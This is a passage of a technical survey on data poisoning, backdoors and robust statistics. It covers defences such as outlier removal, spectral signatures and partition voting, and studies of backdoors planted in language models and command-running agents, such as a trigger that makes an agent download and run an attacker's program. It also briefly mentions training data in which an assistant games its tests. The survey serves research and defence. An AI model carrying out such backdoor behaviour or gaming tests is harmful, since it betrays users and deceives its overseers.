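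### How much damage outlier removal still allows

A common defence against poisoning is to delete training examples that look unusual and train on the rest. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated how much harm any attacker could still do to a classifier with this defence. Their attacker knows the defence and all the clean examples, and adds a fixed number of poisoned ones.

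The defence has two rules. One deletes examples that lie too far from the centre of their class, and the other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. Poison has an effect only if it lies in the set F of examples that pass both rules. For any parameters θ, the total loss on clean and poisoned data, divided by n, is therefore at most

(1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + (m/n) · max L(θ, x, y), with the maximum over all (x, y) in F.

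The sum covers the clean examples. The second term is the loss from the worst attack on a fixed θ, which places all m examples at the point of F with the highest loss. Training picks the θ with the smallest total loss, so the loss after training can't exceed the bound at any θ, and the smallest value of the bound is a certificate. The certificate carries over to new data if the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on test data and deleting outliers hardly changes the clean data. The loss must also be convex, since training could otherwise get stuck at a bad local minimum.

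Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class centres, which no real defender has. They tested support vector machines that told the digit 1 from 7, or dogs from fish. Even with poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4 percent, and the certified limits were 7 and 10 percent. But on IMDB film reviews, 3 percent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives an attacker many ways to place poison inside F.

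A real defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With centres estimated this way, 30 percent poison raised the error on digits from 1 to 40 percent, and on dogs and fish from 1 to 22 percent. The attack on digits put nearly all its examples in one place, which pulled the class centre towards them and tilted the line between the centres, so that F included points far outside its original boundary. At 5 percent poison or less, the certificate still guaranteed a low loss. A robust estimate of the centres, such as the one the 2016 filter gives, would be harder to shift.

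Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then attacked five kinds of outlier removal. Besides the two rules above, they tested three that delete, respectively, examples with a high loss, examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, and examples that don't fit the main directions of variation in the data. Each defence deleted 5 percent of every class. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Adding poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data raised the test error from 3 to 24 percent on the Enron spam messages and from 12 to 29 percent on the film reviews. Earlier attacks, which ignored defences, failed against the same rules.

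These attacks work because the poisoned examples make one another look normal. An example far from all clean data has close neighbours if the attacker adds several copies of it. Enough copies can also create one of the dataset's main directions of variation, so that they fit the data. Koh and colleagues prove that two distinct points are enough for the strongest attack on a two-class support vector machine. They add that strengthening regularisation as a defence can increase the damage, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples without changing its answers elsewhere.

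The filter and Sever, its extension to model training, were designed to catch coordinated outliers by looking for a direction in which many points deviate together. The rule based on main directions of variation does almost the opposite, deleting points that lie outside those directions rather than points that are extreme along the direction of greatest variation.

### A network that fails on cue

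All these attacks raise the ordinary test error, so a defender with a clean test set would notice them. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied an attack that testing on clean data misses. They assumed a user pays an outside company to train a network, or downloads a pretrained one, and accepts it if it does well on the user's own validation data. The attacker controls the whole training process but can't change the network's architecture.

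On MNIST, Gu and colleagues trained networks to misread one chosen digit as another when a single bright pixel appeared in a corner of the image. They tried all 90 pairs of digits. The poisoned networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned network's, and they gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.9 percent of images with the bright pixel.

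They then attacked a detector of American traffic signs, using triggers the size of a sticky note. The detector classified 90 to 94 percent of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 87 to 90 percent, compared with 90 percent for a detector without the backdoor. When they stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

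A related backdoor partly survived retraining for another task. After the user retrained the last layers of the network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9 percent without the trigger and 61.6 percent with it.

An attacker who does not control the training can still plant a backdoor by poisoning the data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added images to CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The added images showed one class but carried a small mark and were labelled as another. In most of their runs, 250 such images were enough for the network to assign about 90 percent or more of marked test images to that other class, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at 92 to 93 percent.

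### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues proposed a defence that applies the idea behind the filter inside the network. A deep network turns each image into a series of number lists, one per layer, and the later lists record features that are useful for telling classes apart. The trigger is an excellent clue to the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify it in these internal representations. The defence works as follows:

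1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each class, collect the representations of its training images from a late layer and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which they vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and delete those with the highest scores. The number deleted is 1.5 times an upper limit on the number of poisoned images.
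5. Train a new network on the remaining images.

A lemma gives a condition under which this works. Suppose that a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, and that neither the clean nor the poisoned representations have a variance above σ² in any direction. If the distance D between their two averages satisfies

D² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cutoff along the top direction has less than a fraction ε of the clean images beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones inside it. As with the filter, a wide enough gap between the averages pulls the top direction towards the poison. For ε = 0.1 the averages must be about 8 standard deviations apart, and for ε = 0.01 about 24.

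In the main experiments with 500 poisoned images, the mark changed 90 to almost 100 percent of predictions before the defence. The defence left at most seven of the 500 images in the training set. After retraining, the mark changed predictions no more than one percentage point more often than on a network trained on clean data. The worst case was an attack with 250 images, of which 57 remained, but the success rate still dropped from 74 to 2 percent. The defence also worked when cats and dogs were merged into one class to make the clean images more varied. It found nothing when applied to the raw pixels, because natural variation between images hid the mark.

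The defence fails when the representations of poisoned and clean images don't separate. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it against poisoned images that show no visible trigger and appear to have the right label. The paper reports that for most pairs of classes, the defence found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800, although it was given the class to search and could flag 135 images. In the best case it found about half.

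### SPECTRE and the shape of clean data

The defence can also select the wrong direction when clean images vary more along some natural direction than the poison makes the class vary along its own. Suppose the clean representations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in every other. Poison makes up 5 percent of the class and is displaced by 12 in one of the other directions. It raises the variance there from 1 to about 8, but the natural direction has a variance of nearly 100, so the defence selects the natural direction.

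*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore first rescales the representations so that the clean ones have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the poisoned direction then stands out, with a variance of 8 against 1. The rescaling needs the covariance of the clean representations, which the defender has to estimate from poisoned data. The ordinary covariance includes the poison's contribution, so rescaling with it gives every direction a variance of exactly 1 and erases the signal. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimate of the mean and covariance, then scores each image with a measure that can take several suspicious directions into account.

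*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs poison for which it proves that filtering doesn't reduce the poisoned share at all if the data isn't rescaled first, or is rescaled with an ordinary covariance.

Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor in every benchmark attack that had succeeded, including some whose poison earlier methods could not detect. But *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which tested attacks on a procedure that compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one, found that SPECTRE could not separate poisoned samples from clean ones on CIFAR-10 and gave inconsistent results across datasets. In the same tests, poisoned samples mostly had lower average scores than clean ones under the original spectral method, so deleting high-scoring samples would have removed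 the wrong data.

Both defences thus need the poison to stand apart in the network's representations, and an attacker who knows this can try to prevent it. SPECTRE also needs enough clean data to estimate a covariance matrix. The theory requires about d²/ε² samples, or 1.6 million for d = 64 features and ε = 0.05, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. SPECTRE's success on the benchmarks suggests that far fewer samples can suffice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

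### A vote among separately trained models

A different kind of defence makes no assumption about what poison looks like. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into k separate groups, trains one model on each and returns the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group based on its content, so adding or removing one example affects only one group.

The certificate comes from counting votes. Suppose that 250 models vote on an input, with 180 for one class and 60 for the runner-up. Each example that the attacker adds or removes can change at most one vote, and moving a vote from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by 2. The gap is 120, so an attacker who makes up to 59 changes cannot alter the answer. The certificate applies to a single input, including one that contains a trigger, and it covers any kind of poison. The method reduces accuracy,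 since each model is trained on only 1/250 of the data.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, asked how far any defence could improve on this. Their conjecture concerns an adversary who knows the distribution of clean data and can both add and remove examples. If even the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean examples to predict a given input accurately, then with a training set of N examples no defence can withstand more than about

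N/n

poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For N = 50,000 and n = 500, the lethal dose would be on the order of 100. The intuition is that a random group of n examples would then contain one poisoned example on average, and a learner can't count on seeing enough clean data.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple tasks. In one, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups with k labels. It needs about k examples, and an attacker can defeat every reasonable learner by poisoning about 1/k of the data. At the other extreme, the learner has to memorise the label of each of m inputs separately, and the same relation holds with m in place of k. They also prove the conjecture for Gaussian classes with equal spread in every direction.

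If the conjecture is right, voting is close to the best possible defence. A defender can make about N/n groups of n examples each, and the attacker then has to spoil a fixed share of the groups. To withstand more poison, the defender needs a method that learns from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues altered the training images in better ways to get more out of each one, which doubled the certified robustness of voting on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, without losing accuracy.

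The conjecture seems too pessimistic for very noisy labels, though. Suppose an input has its proper label in 50.5 percent of the examples and another label in the rest. A majority vote needs about 16,000 examples to be right nine times out of ten, so the conjecture puts the lethal dose for a million examples at around 60. But the proper label leads by about 10,000 among the million examples, and an attacker has to add roughly that many to overturn it. The discrepancy grows as the lead shrinks, so a constant factor cannot account for it. Wang and colleagues' general argument shows only that the number of examples needed for learning is at least inversely proportional to the distance between the distributions the learner must distinguish, and noisy labels require many more than this minimum.

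### 250 documents

Language models learn mainly from text collected from the public web, where anyone can publish. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues concluded that it was practical for an outsider to alter such datasets. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the Carlini group's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a typical training collection.

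Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of documents matters instead. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish into each training set. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 72 models.

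With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. It worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text.

The corruption fractions follow from the paper's own figures. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000.

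| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Corruption fraction ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, ε is about one token in 620,000. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could reach a share of Dolma about 1,700 times as large.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on it.

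The experiments are limited mainly because the planted behaviours were simple and the models poisoned in pretraining didn't go through the later training that real products receive. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

### Why a low average error doesn't rule out a backdoor

In robust statistics, an ε of 0.00016 percent is a very mild attack. The unavoidable error is of order ε or √ε, depending on the assumptions. If the number of outliers is fixed, the guarantee therefore gets stronger as clean data are added, even though the backdoor still works as well as before.

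There is no contradiction, because the two concern different inputs. Let q be the probability that a clean input contains the trigger. A model that behaves perfectly on all other inputs and fails every time the trigger appears has an error of only q on clean data. Suppose that a theorem guaranteed an error of at most √ε for the largest model, which is about 0.13 percent. A backdoor could satisfy that guarantee if its trigger occurred in fewer than one clean input in 800. A guarantee of ε would still permit any trigger rarer than one in 620,000. An attacker can choose a string that never occurs in ordinary text, so that q is practically zero, and then no limit on the average error excludes the backdoor, however small the limit is. (Nobody has proved such a theorem for large language models, so this concerns what a guarantee could achieve at best.)

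Guarantees about parameters have the same gap. Suppose one input to a linear model records whether the trigger is present. This input is always zero in clean data, so its weight doesn't affect clean predictions, and only the poisoned examples determine that weight. Theorems that bound the error in every parameter avoid the problem by assuming that clean inputs vary in every direction, but this assumption fails when the trigger never appears in clean data.

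The experiments fit this account. Backdoored networks in the work of Gu and of Tran kept almost all of their accuracy on clean images. Tran and colleagues also found that robust training methods designed to protect average accuracy did not reliably detect the poisoned images.

The strongest evidence against the argument would be a proof that, for some realistic class of models, a low average error on clean data forces correct behaviour on triggered inputs as well. This could be true if such models were unable to treat a rare string as special without also changing their answers to other inputs. Experiments could also count against it if researchers trained models with a method that limits the average error, let attackers who know the method choose the triggers and add hundreds of poisoned documents, and found that the backdoors repeatedly failed to form. A finding that successful backdoors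 raise the ordinary error of large models by more than the guarantees allow would also be evidence against it, but the increases measured so far have been close to zero.

The argument does not apply to voting certificates, because they cover individual inputs, but they would be very hard to use here. Even a unanimous vote needs more than 500 models to withstand 250 added documents. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 520 million each, roughly a twenty-third of what the 600-million-parameter model was trained on.

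### Agents poisoned in pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed the open question of whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the rest of training. They built agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The attacker could add documents amounting to at most 0.1 percent of the pretraining text and knew nothing about the later stages. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

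The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, then put each through clean fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which would occur naturally on that company's machines. The table gives the share of test requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

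| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare symbols as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts, and they did as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned agents. These results come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent were much less effective, with a success rate of 3.2 percent for the file path at the largest size. The trigger also worked with file paths absent from the poison.

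Whether a guarantee of low average error rules out the backdoor depends on the distribution it covers. The file path is rare in web text as a whole, so a model can have a low average error on that text and still misbehave when the path appears. On the target's own computers, the path may appear in many requests, and a guarantee of low average error on those requests would rule out the backdoor. But developers train on web text, and they would need clean data from the target's requests to get that guarantee.

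The high success rates required far more than 250 poisoned documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1 percent corresponds to about 500,000 documents, or 100 million tokens. At 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for only 1.4 percent of requests, in a single training run with the rare symbols. At 0.01 percent, with 20 times as much poison, it did so for only 0.8 percent, a reversal that Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. The 2,500 documents contain about as many tokens as the 250 that reliably produced gibberish, so a harmful action that has to survive later training seems to need much more poison than a simple disruption that doesn't.

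The attack was more successful on larger models in every setting, but the largest had only 4 billion parameters, so extrapolating to leading models is speculative. The planted command was also a fixed string. It is still unknown whether poison could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as subtle flaws in the code an agent writes. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run than to filter out the poison, because filters would have to catch nearly all of it.

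### When clean data strengthen the poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data barely weaken a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean data can even create one.

Their simplest experiment used a small network for MNIST digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training set also held 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training, the patch made the network read 9.8 percent of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as a 7. When the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, the corruption fraction fell from 20 to about 4 percent, but the share of 5, 6, 8 and 9 test images that the patch turned into a 7 rose to 60.5 percent. When they instead added 9,000 more clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the share was 6.2 percent. In both cases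 the network still read nearly all patched digits from 0 to 4 as a 7, so the clean data affected only how far the backdoor spread to other digits.

In language models, adding clean data could turn poison that had no effect into a reliable backdoor. Clarke and colleagues made their poison from 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that such data can pass on a hidden trait to a copy of the same model. Each request for a list mentioned Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists from the unaltered model, requested with other names or none, it answered in German 72 percent of the questions that mentioned Michael and none of the others. Training on the poison alone for just as long had no effect, and with 20 times as much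 poison but no clean data, the model answered at most 4 percent of the Michael questions in German.

They explain this with a regression model that has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). In the poisoned examples, the two always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. Regularisation favours the task, because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller weight. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the trait never shows. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples of the same task, the model predicts that a fraction

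1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

of the trait appears when the trigger is present. The constants a and c describe how strongly regularisation resists changing the two weights. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the fraction is 3 percent without clean data and 76 percent with 100,000 clean examples.

The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data have no effect, and the experimental results mostly match this prediction. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. The formula doesn't explain why one of the two language models learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

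In a further experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of harmful behaviour, in which an assistant games the test it is supposed to pass. Each example included an instruction asking for this behaviour. When the model was trained on these examples alone, it gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions under the same instruction, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When 80 percent of the examples were clean ones with a normal instruction, the rate under the gaming instruction was 15.7 percent, while the rate under the normal instruction hardly changed.

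Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two small language models and almost always trained only a small set of added parameters. Nobody has tested the effect in pretraining. In several earlier studies, clean data weakened the poison or made no difference, so the effect isn't universal. But it undermines a natural test for a suspicious batch of training data, which is to train a model on that batch alone and see whether anything goes wrong. A batch can pass this test and still create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with harmless data of the same kind.

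## From 2019: robust statistics and robust optimisation compared and combined

A model that learns from public data and is then used by strangers may face both poisoning and evasion. Taking one defence from each theory can fail, because some methods that protect against changes after training increase the harm from earlier poisoning. Since 2019, researchers have explained why the two theories can imply opposite treatments of the same data, and have begun to combine them.

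### Who moves first

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* traces the conflict to the order in which the adversary and the learner act. In robust statistics, the adversary corrupts the data before the learner chooses the parameters. The learner can search the data for signs of corruption, and will use the model on clean data. In robust optimisation, the learner chooses the parameters first, and the adversary then changes the data on which the model will be used.

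If the corruption came first, the learner can consider every clean distribution Q that might plausibly lie behind the observed data, and pick the one that some model fits best:

minimise over θ: min E_Q[L(θ, z)], with the minimum over plausible clean distributions Q,

where z stands for an example. This is a min-min problem, because the learner chooses both θ and Q. If the change comes later, the adversary chooses Q, which gives a min-max problem:

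minimise over θ: max E_Q[L(θ, z)], with the maximum over possible future distributions Q.

Some classical robust estimators solve min-min problems, as Nan Jiang and Weijun Xie showed for the median. They gave each of n numbers xᵢ a weight wᵢ and minimised Σ wᵢ(θ − xᵢ)² over both θ and the weights, subject to Σ 1/wᵢ = n². The best weights are inversely proportional to the distances |θ − xᵢ|. With those weights, the sum equals the square of the average distance, and the θ that minimises the average distance is the median. But min-min problems are usually not convex, so they can be hard to solve.

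### Two ways to surround the data

The min-max problem over distributions is called distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO. Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf with the first example, a 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Modern versions usually let the adversary pick any distribution within some distance of the observed data, so the choice of distance determines what the adversary can do.

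With a reweighting distance, the adversary can change how much each observed example counts but cannot create new ones. This suits a service whose mix of users may change, since the adversary gives more weight to any group the model serves badly. If the budget is small and the loss is bounded, the worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses.

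With a Wasserstein distance, the adversary moves the examples themselves. The basic Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. Moving every example by 0.1 therefore uses as much of the budget as moving one example in ten by 1.

If an adversary may move a linear classifier's inputs by r on average but cannot change the labels, the worst-case hinge loss is exactly the average loss plus r‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is again the dual norm of the weights. Xu and colleagues derived the same penalty in 2008 for overlapping classes. The Wasserstein version does not require overlap, because the adversary can split an example and send a tiny part of it very far away, where the hinge loss rises in proportion to the distance.

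### Adversarial training and a certificate for the average loss

Adversarial training is a special case of DRO. In Kim and Kwon's formulation, moving an input by up to ρ carries no penalty and moving it further carries an infinite one, so the worst-case loss is the robust risk. An ordinary Wasserstein constraint limits only the average distance moved, so an adversary can leave most inputs alone and move a few a long way.

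In 2018 Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi used the Wasserstein version to obtain a certificate. They charge the adversary a price λ per unit of squared distance, so the most that the adversary can gain from example z is

φ(z) = max [ L(θ, z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖² ], with the maximum over all z′.

Wherever the adversary moves z, the loss there is at most φ(z) plus λ times the squared distance moved. If the squared distances average at most r², it follows that

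expected loss after the attack ≤ E[φ(z)] + λr².

This holds for every λ ≥ 0, so the learner can use the λ that gives the lowest bound. When the average comes from a sample, the bound must also account for sampling error.

Projected gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation of a deep network. Here, however, if λ is large compared with the curvature of the loss, the expression in brackets has a single peak, and gradient steps will find it. This requires smooth units, which excludes ReLUs because they have corners. A large λ also makes λr² large unless r is small, so the certificate is useful mainly for small shifts. It limits only the average loss, whereas interval bounds and randomised smoothing can guarantee individual predictions.

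### Ten points and three answers

A learner has to summarise a dataset of nine points at 0 and one at 10 by a number θ, and the loss for a point x is (θ − x)². The ordinary answer is the mean, 1, which has an average loss of 9.

Suppose the learner believes that an adversary planted one of the ten points. In the min-min problem, the learner may discard any one point. Discarding the 10 leaves nine zeros, so the answer is 0.

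Now suppose that all ten points are genuine, but any point's weight may double in future. For any θ below 5, the adversary does most harm by raising the weight of the 10 from 0.1 to 0.2. The learner therefore minimises

0.2(10 − θ)² + 0.8θ²,

and the answer is 2. The table gives the expected loss of each answer in three situations.

| What is true | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 is planted, and future data are all 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
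| The 10 is genuine, and nothing changes | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| The 10 is genuine, and its share doubles | 20 | 17 | 16 |

Each of the three answers is best in a different situation, and choosing between them requires knowing something about where the ten numbers came from. If strangers could submit values, 0 may be the sensible answer. If the 10 represents a kind of customer that is becoming more common, 2 is better.

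The first row shows how guarding against future shifts can amplify the effect of poisoned data. If the 10 is planted, the mean has a loss of 1 and the guarded answer a loss of 4. Harmful outliers often have large losses, and a reweighting adversary gives more weight to examples with large losses. If the planted point were at 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would be 100 and the guarded answer 200, while the min-min answer would still be 0.

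A Wasserstein guard neither amplifies nor removes the outlier here. For λ above 1, the formula for φ gives λ/(λ − 1) × (θ − z)². At θ = 1 and r = 1, the certificate is therefore 9λ/(λ − 1) + λ. Its minimum, at λ = 4, is 16, which is the exact worst case, (√9 + 1)². In general the worst case is (√average loss + r)², so the best θ is still the one with the smallest average loss, which is the mean.

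### What the learner knows about clean data

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, argue that the conflict comes from the usual practice in DRO of assuming nothing about the clean distribution, not from the min-max problem itself. As in robust mean estimation, the learner then can't rule out that an outlier is genuine. With squared loss, the worst-case loss is infinite for every θ, because the set of distributions considered includes some that put probability on arbitrarily distant values.

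An assumption about the clean data changes this. If the learner knows that the clean data come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, a 10 among nine zeros is almost certainly corrupted, and only means near 0 remain plausible. The min-max answer is the middle of that range, so it agrees with robust statistics.

Chan and colleagues construct the smallest set of distributions that contains the true one with the required reliability, allowing for both sampling error and corruption. They then consider clean data whose distribution has a known shape but an unknown centre, and whose density has a concave logarithm, as a Gaussian density does. The range of centres in their set is never wider than the confidence interval based on Huber's 1964 estimator, and can be narrower. This settles the conceptual question for such distributions, but the distributions of photographs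 and text are not of this kind.

*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020; first circulated in 2019) relies on a weaker assumption, that the distribution is resilient. A distribution is resilient if deleting any fraction ε of it moves its mean by at most τ. This is essentially the first half of the stability condition behind the 2016 filter.

If two resilient distributions are within total variation distance ε of each other, deleting a fraction ε of the probability mass from each can leave the same distribution. By resilience, its mean is within τ of both original means, so the original means are at most 2τ apart.

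This suggests an estimator that replaces the observed distribution with the nearest resilient one and returns its mean. The true distribution and the replacement are each within ε of the observed one, so they are within 2ε of each other. If ε = 0.1 and the clean data have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, deleting a fifth of such data moves the mean by at most σ√(0.2/0.8) = σ/2. With unlimited data, the estimate is therefore off by at most σ, regardless of the dimension or how far away the outliers are.

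For tasks other than estimating a mean, Zhu and colleagues use two conditions. The best parameters for the whole distribution must still do well after any fraction ε of it is deleted, and any parameters that do well after such a deletion must do reasonably well on the whole distribution. Under these conditions, the same argument limits the loss in tasks such as linear regression.

The estimator also answers Chan and colleagues' objection that supporters of the min-min approach justify it by its resemblance to known estimators and not by a guarantee. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* derives such a guarantee from the work of Zhu and colleagues. If the set contains only resilient distributions near the observed data, the min-min estimate of a subgaussian mean has the best possible error, up to constant factors. The guarantee covers only accuracy, and finding the nearest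 resilient distribution may take too much computation.

Zhu and colleagues extend the framework to small shifts of all the data, measured by Wasserstein distance. The mean is easy to estimate under such shifts, since shifts that average 0.1 can move it by at most 0.1. Averages of squares are harder to estimate, because an adversary who moves one point in 10,000 from 0 to 1,000 shifts the data by an average of only 0.1 but raises the average square by 100. The paper gives the first finite-sample guarantees for estimating averages of squares and for linear regression under such shifts.

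### A few outliers and small shifts everywhere

A real dataset may contain slight errors in every record as well as a few fakes. Total variation distance counts every altered record in full, even if the change is tiny. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the records move, so a single distant fake can dominate it. In the ten-point dataset, the planted 10 puts the data at a total variation distance of 0.1 and a Wasserstein distance of 1 from the clean zeros. If the planted point were at 1,000, the total variation distance would still be 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance would be 100.

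*Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021), by Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, defines a distance that handles both kinds of error. It ignores the fraction ε of the data that would have to move farthest, then measures the Wasserstein distance for the rest. With ε = 0.1, the distance between the ten points and the clean zeros is 0. The paper tests this distance by training generative networks, which learn to produce new data similar to their training data, on contaminated data.

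Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, built a min-max problem around this distance. In their model, the adversary shifts the data by up to r on average and corrupts a fraction ε arbitrarily, all before training, and the learner is judged on clean data. The clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction. If the loss at the best parameters changes by at most L per unit of movement in the data, the excess risk is at most of order

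L(r + √(dε)).

They also prove that no method can do better in general. But if the loss depends on only k linear combinations of the d inputs (k = 1 for a linear model), the second term shrinks to √(kε). For a linear model with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, it falls from 10 to 0.1.

An efficient method can match these rates only if it is given at least rough values for r and either ε or the limit on the variance. The general theorem also needs a lot of data, because r must be at least the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from. That distance shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so with d = 10, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data.

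The main experiments used linear regression with ten dimensions, 10 to 100 samples and r = ε = 0.1. The new method had low excess risk when the researchers set its assumed corruption fraction to the true value or twice that. They chose outliers for which the error of ordinary Wasserstein DRO grows without limit as the outliers become more extreme. The tests therefore confirm the theory but don't show how much the method would help against typical errors.

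Another strategy is to clean the data first and then apply ordinary Wasserstein DRO. Nietert and colleagues tried this with the standard filter in 2023 and found that it gave a much worse guarantee. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) makes the strategy work by using a filter that examines many directions at once. When the cleaned data and the true distribution are projected onto any k dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between them is at most of order √(kε) + r, plus sampling error. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/k) for k above 2 and as 1/√n for smaller k. The algorithm is efficient, and the guarantee holds for every k at once.

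### Poison before training and shifts after it

These methods assume that all the corruption happens before training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) considers both an adversary who poisons the training data under the strong contamination model and a later shift in the test data, limited by Wasserstein distance.

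They object to the 2023 approach of putting both kinds of change into one set and guarding against the worst distribution in it. As r shrinks to zero, this approach comes close to keeping the fraction 1 − ε of the data with the largest losses, which is the opposite of removing outliers. In the ten-point example with ε = 0.1, the adversary would discard a zero and keep the 10, and the answer would rise from 1 to 1.11.

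That calculation leaves out the limit on the clean variance, which is also part of the 2023 method. A distribution with one ninth of its weight at 10 and the rest at 0 has a variance of nearly 10. If the limit is 1, the set excludes this distribution, and the min-max answer is close to 0. The objection is therefore strongest when the learner knows only a loose limit on the variance.

Li and colleagues treat the two problems separately. For a linear model with a suitable convex loss, the worst loss after the shift equals the average loss on clean data plus a penalty:

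E[L(w, x, y)] + rζ‖w‖*,

where ζ is the steepest slope of the loss. The penalty does not depend on the data, so poison can affect only the first term. The algorithm needs averages of the clean inputs, each multiplied by a bounded coefficient, and obtains them at every step from a robust mean estimator of the kind developed since 2016.

The error is of order ‖w‖σζ√ε, where w is the best weight vector and σ² bounds the variance of the inputs in every direction. It does not grow with the dimension d, and about d/ε samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The problem reduces to ordinary robust learning when there is no shift and to ordinary DRO when there is no poison. Li and colleagues describe this as the first rigorous guarantee with an efficient algorithm for both problems together.

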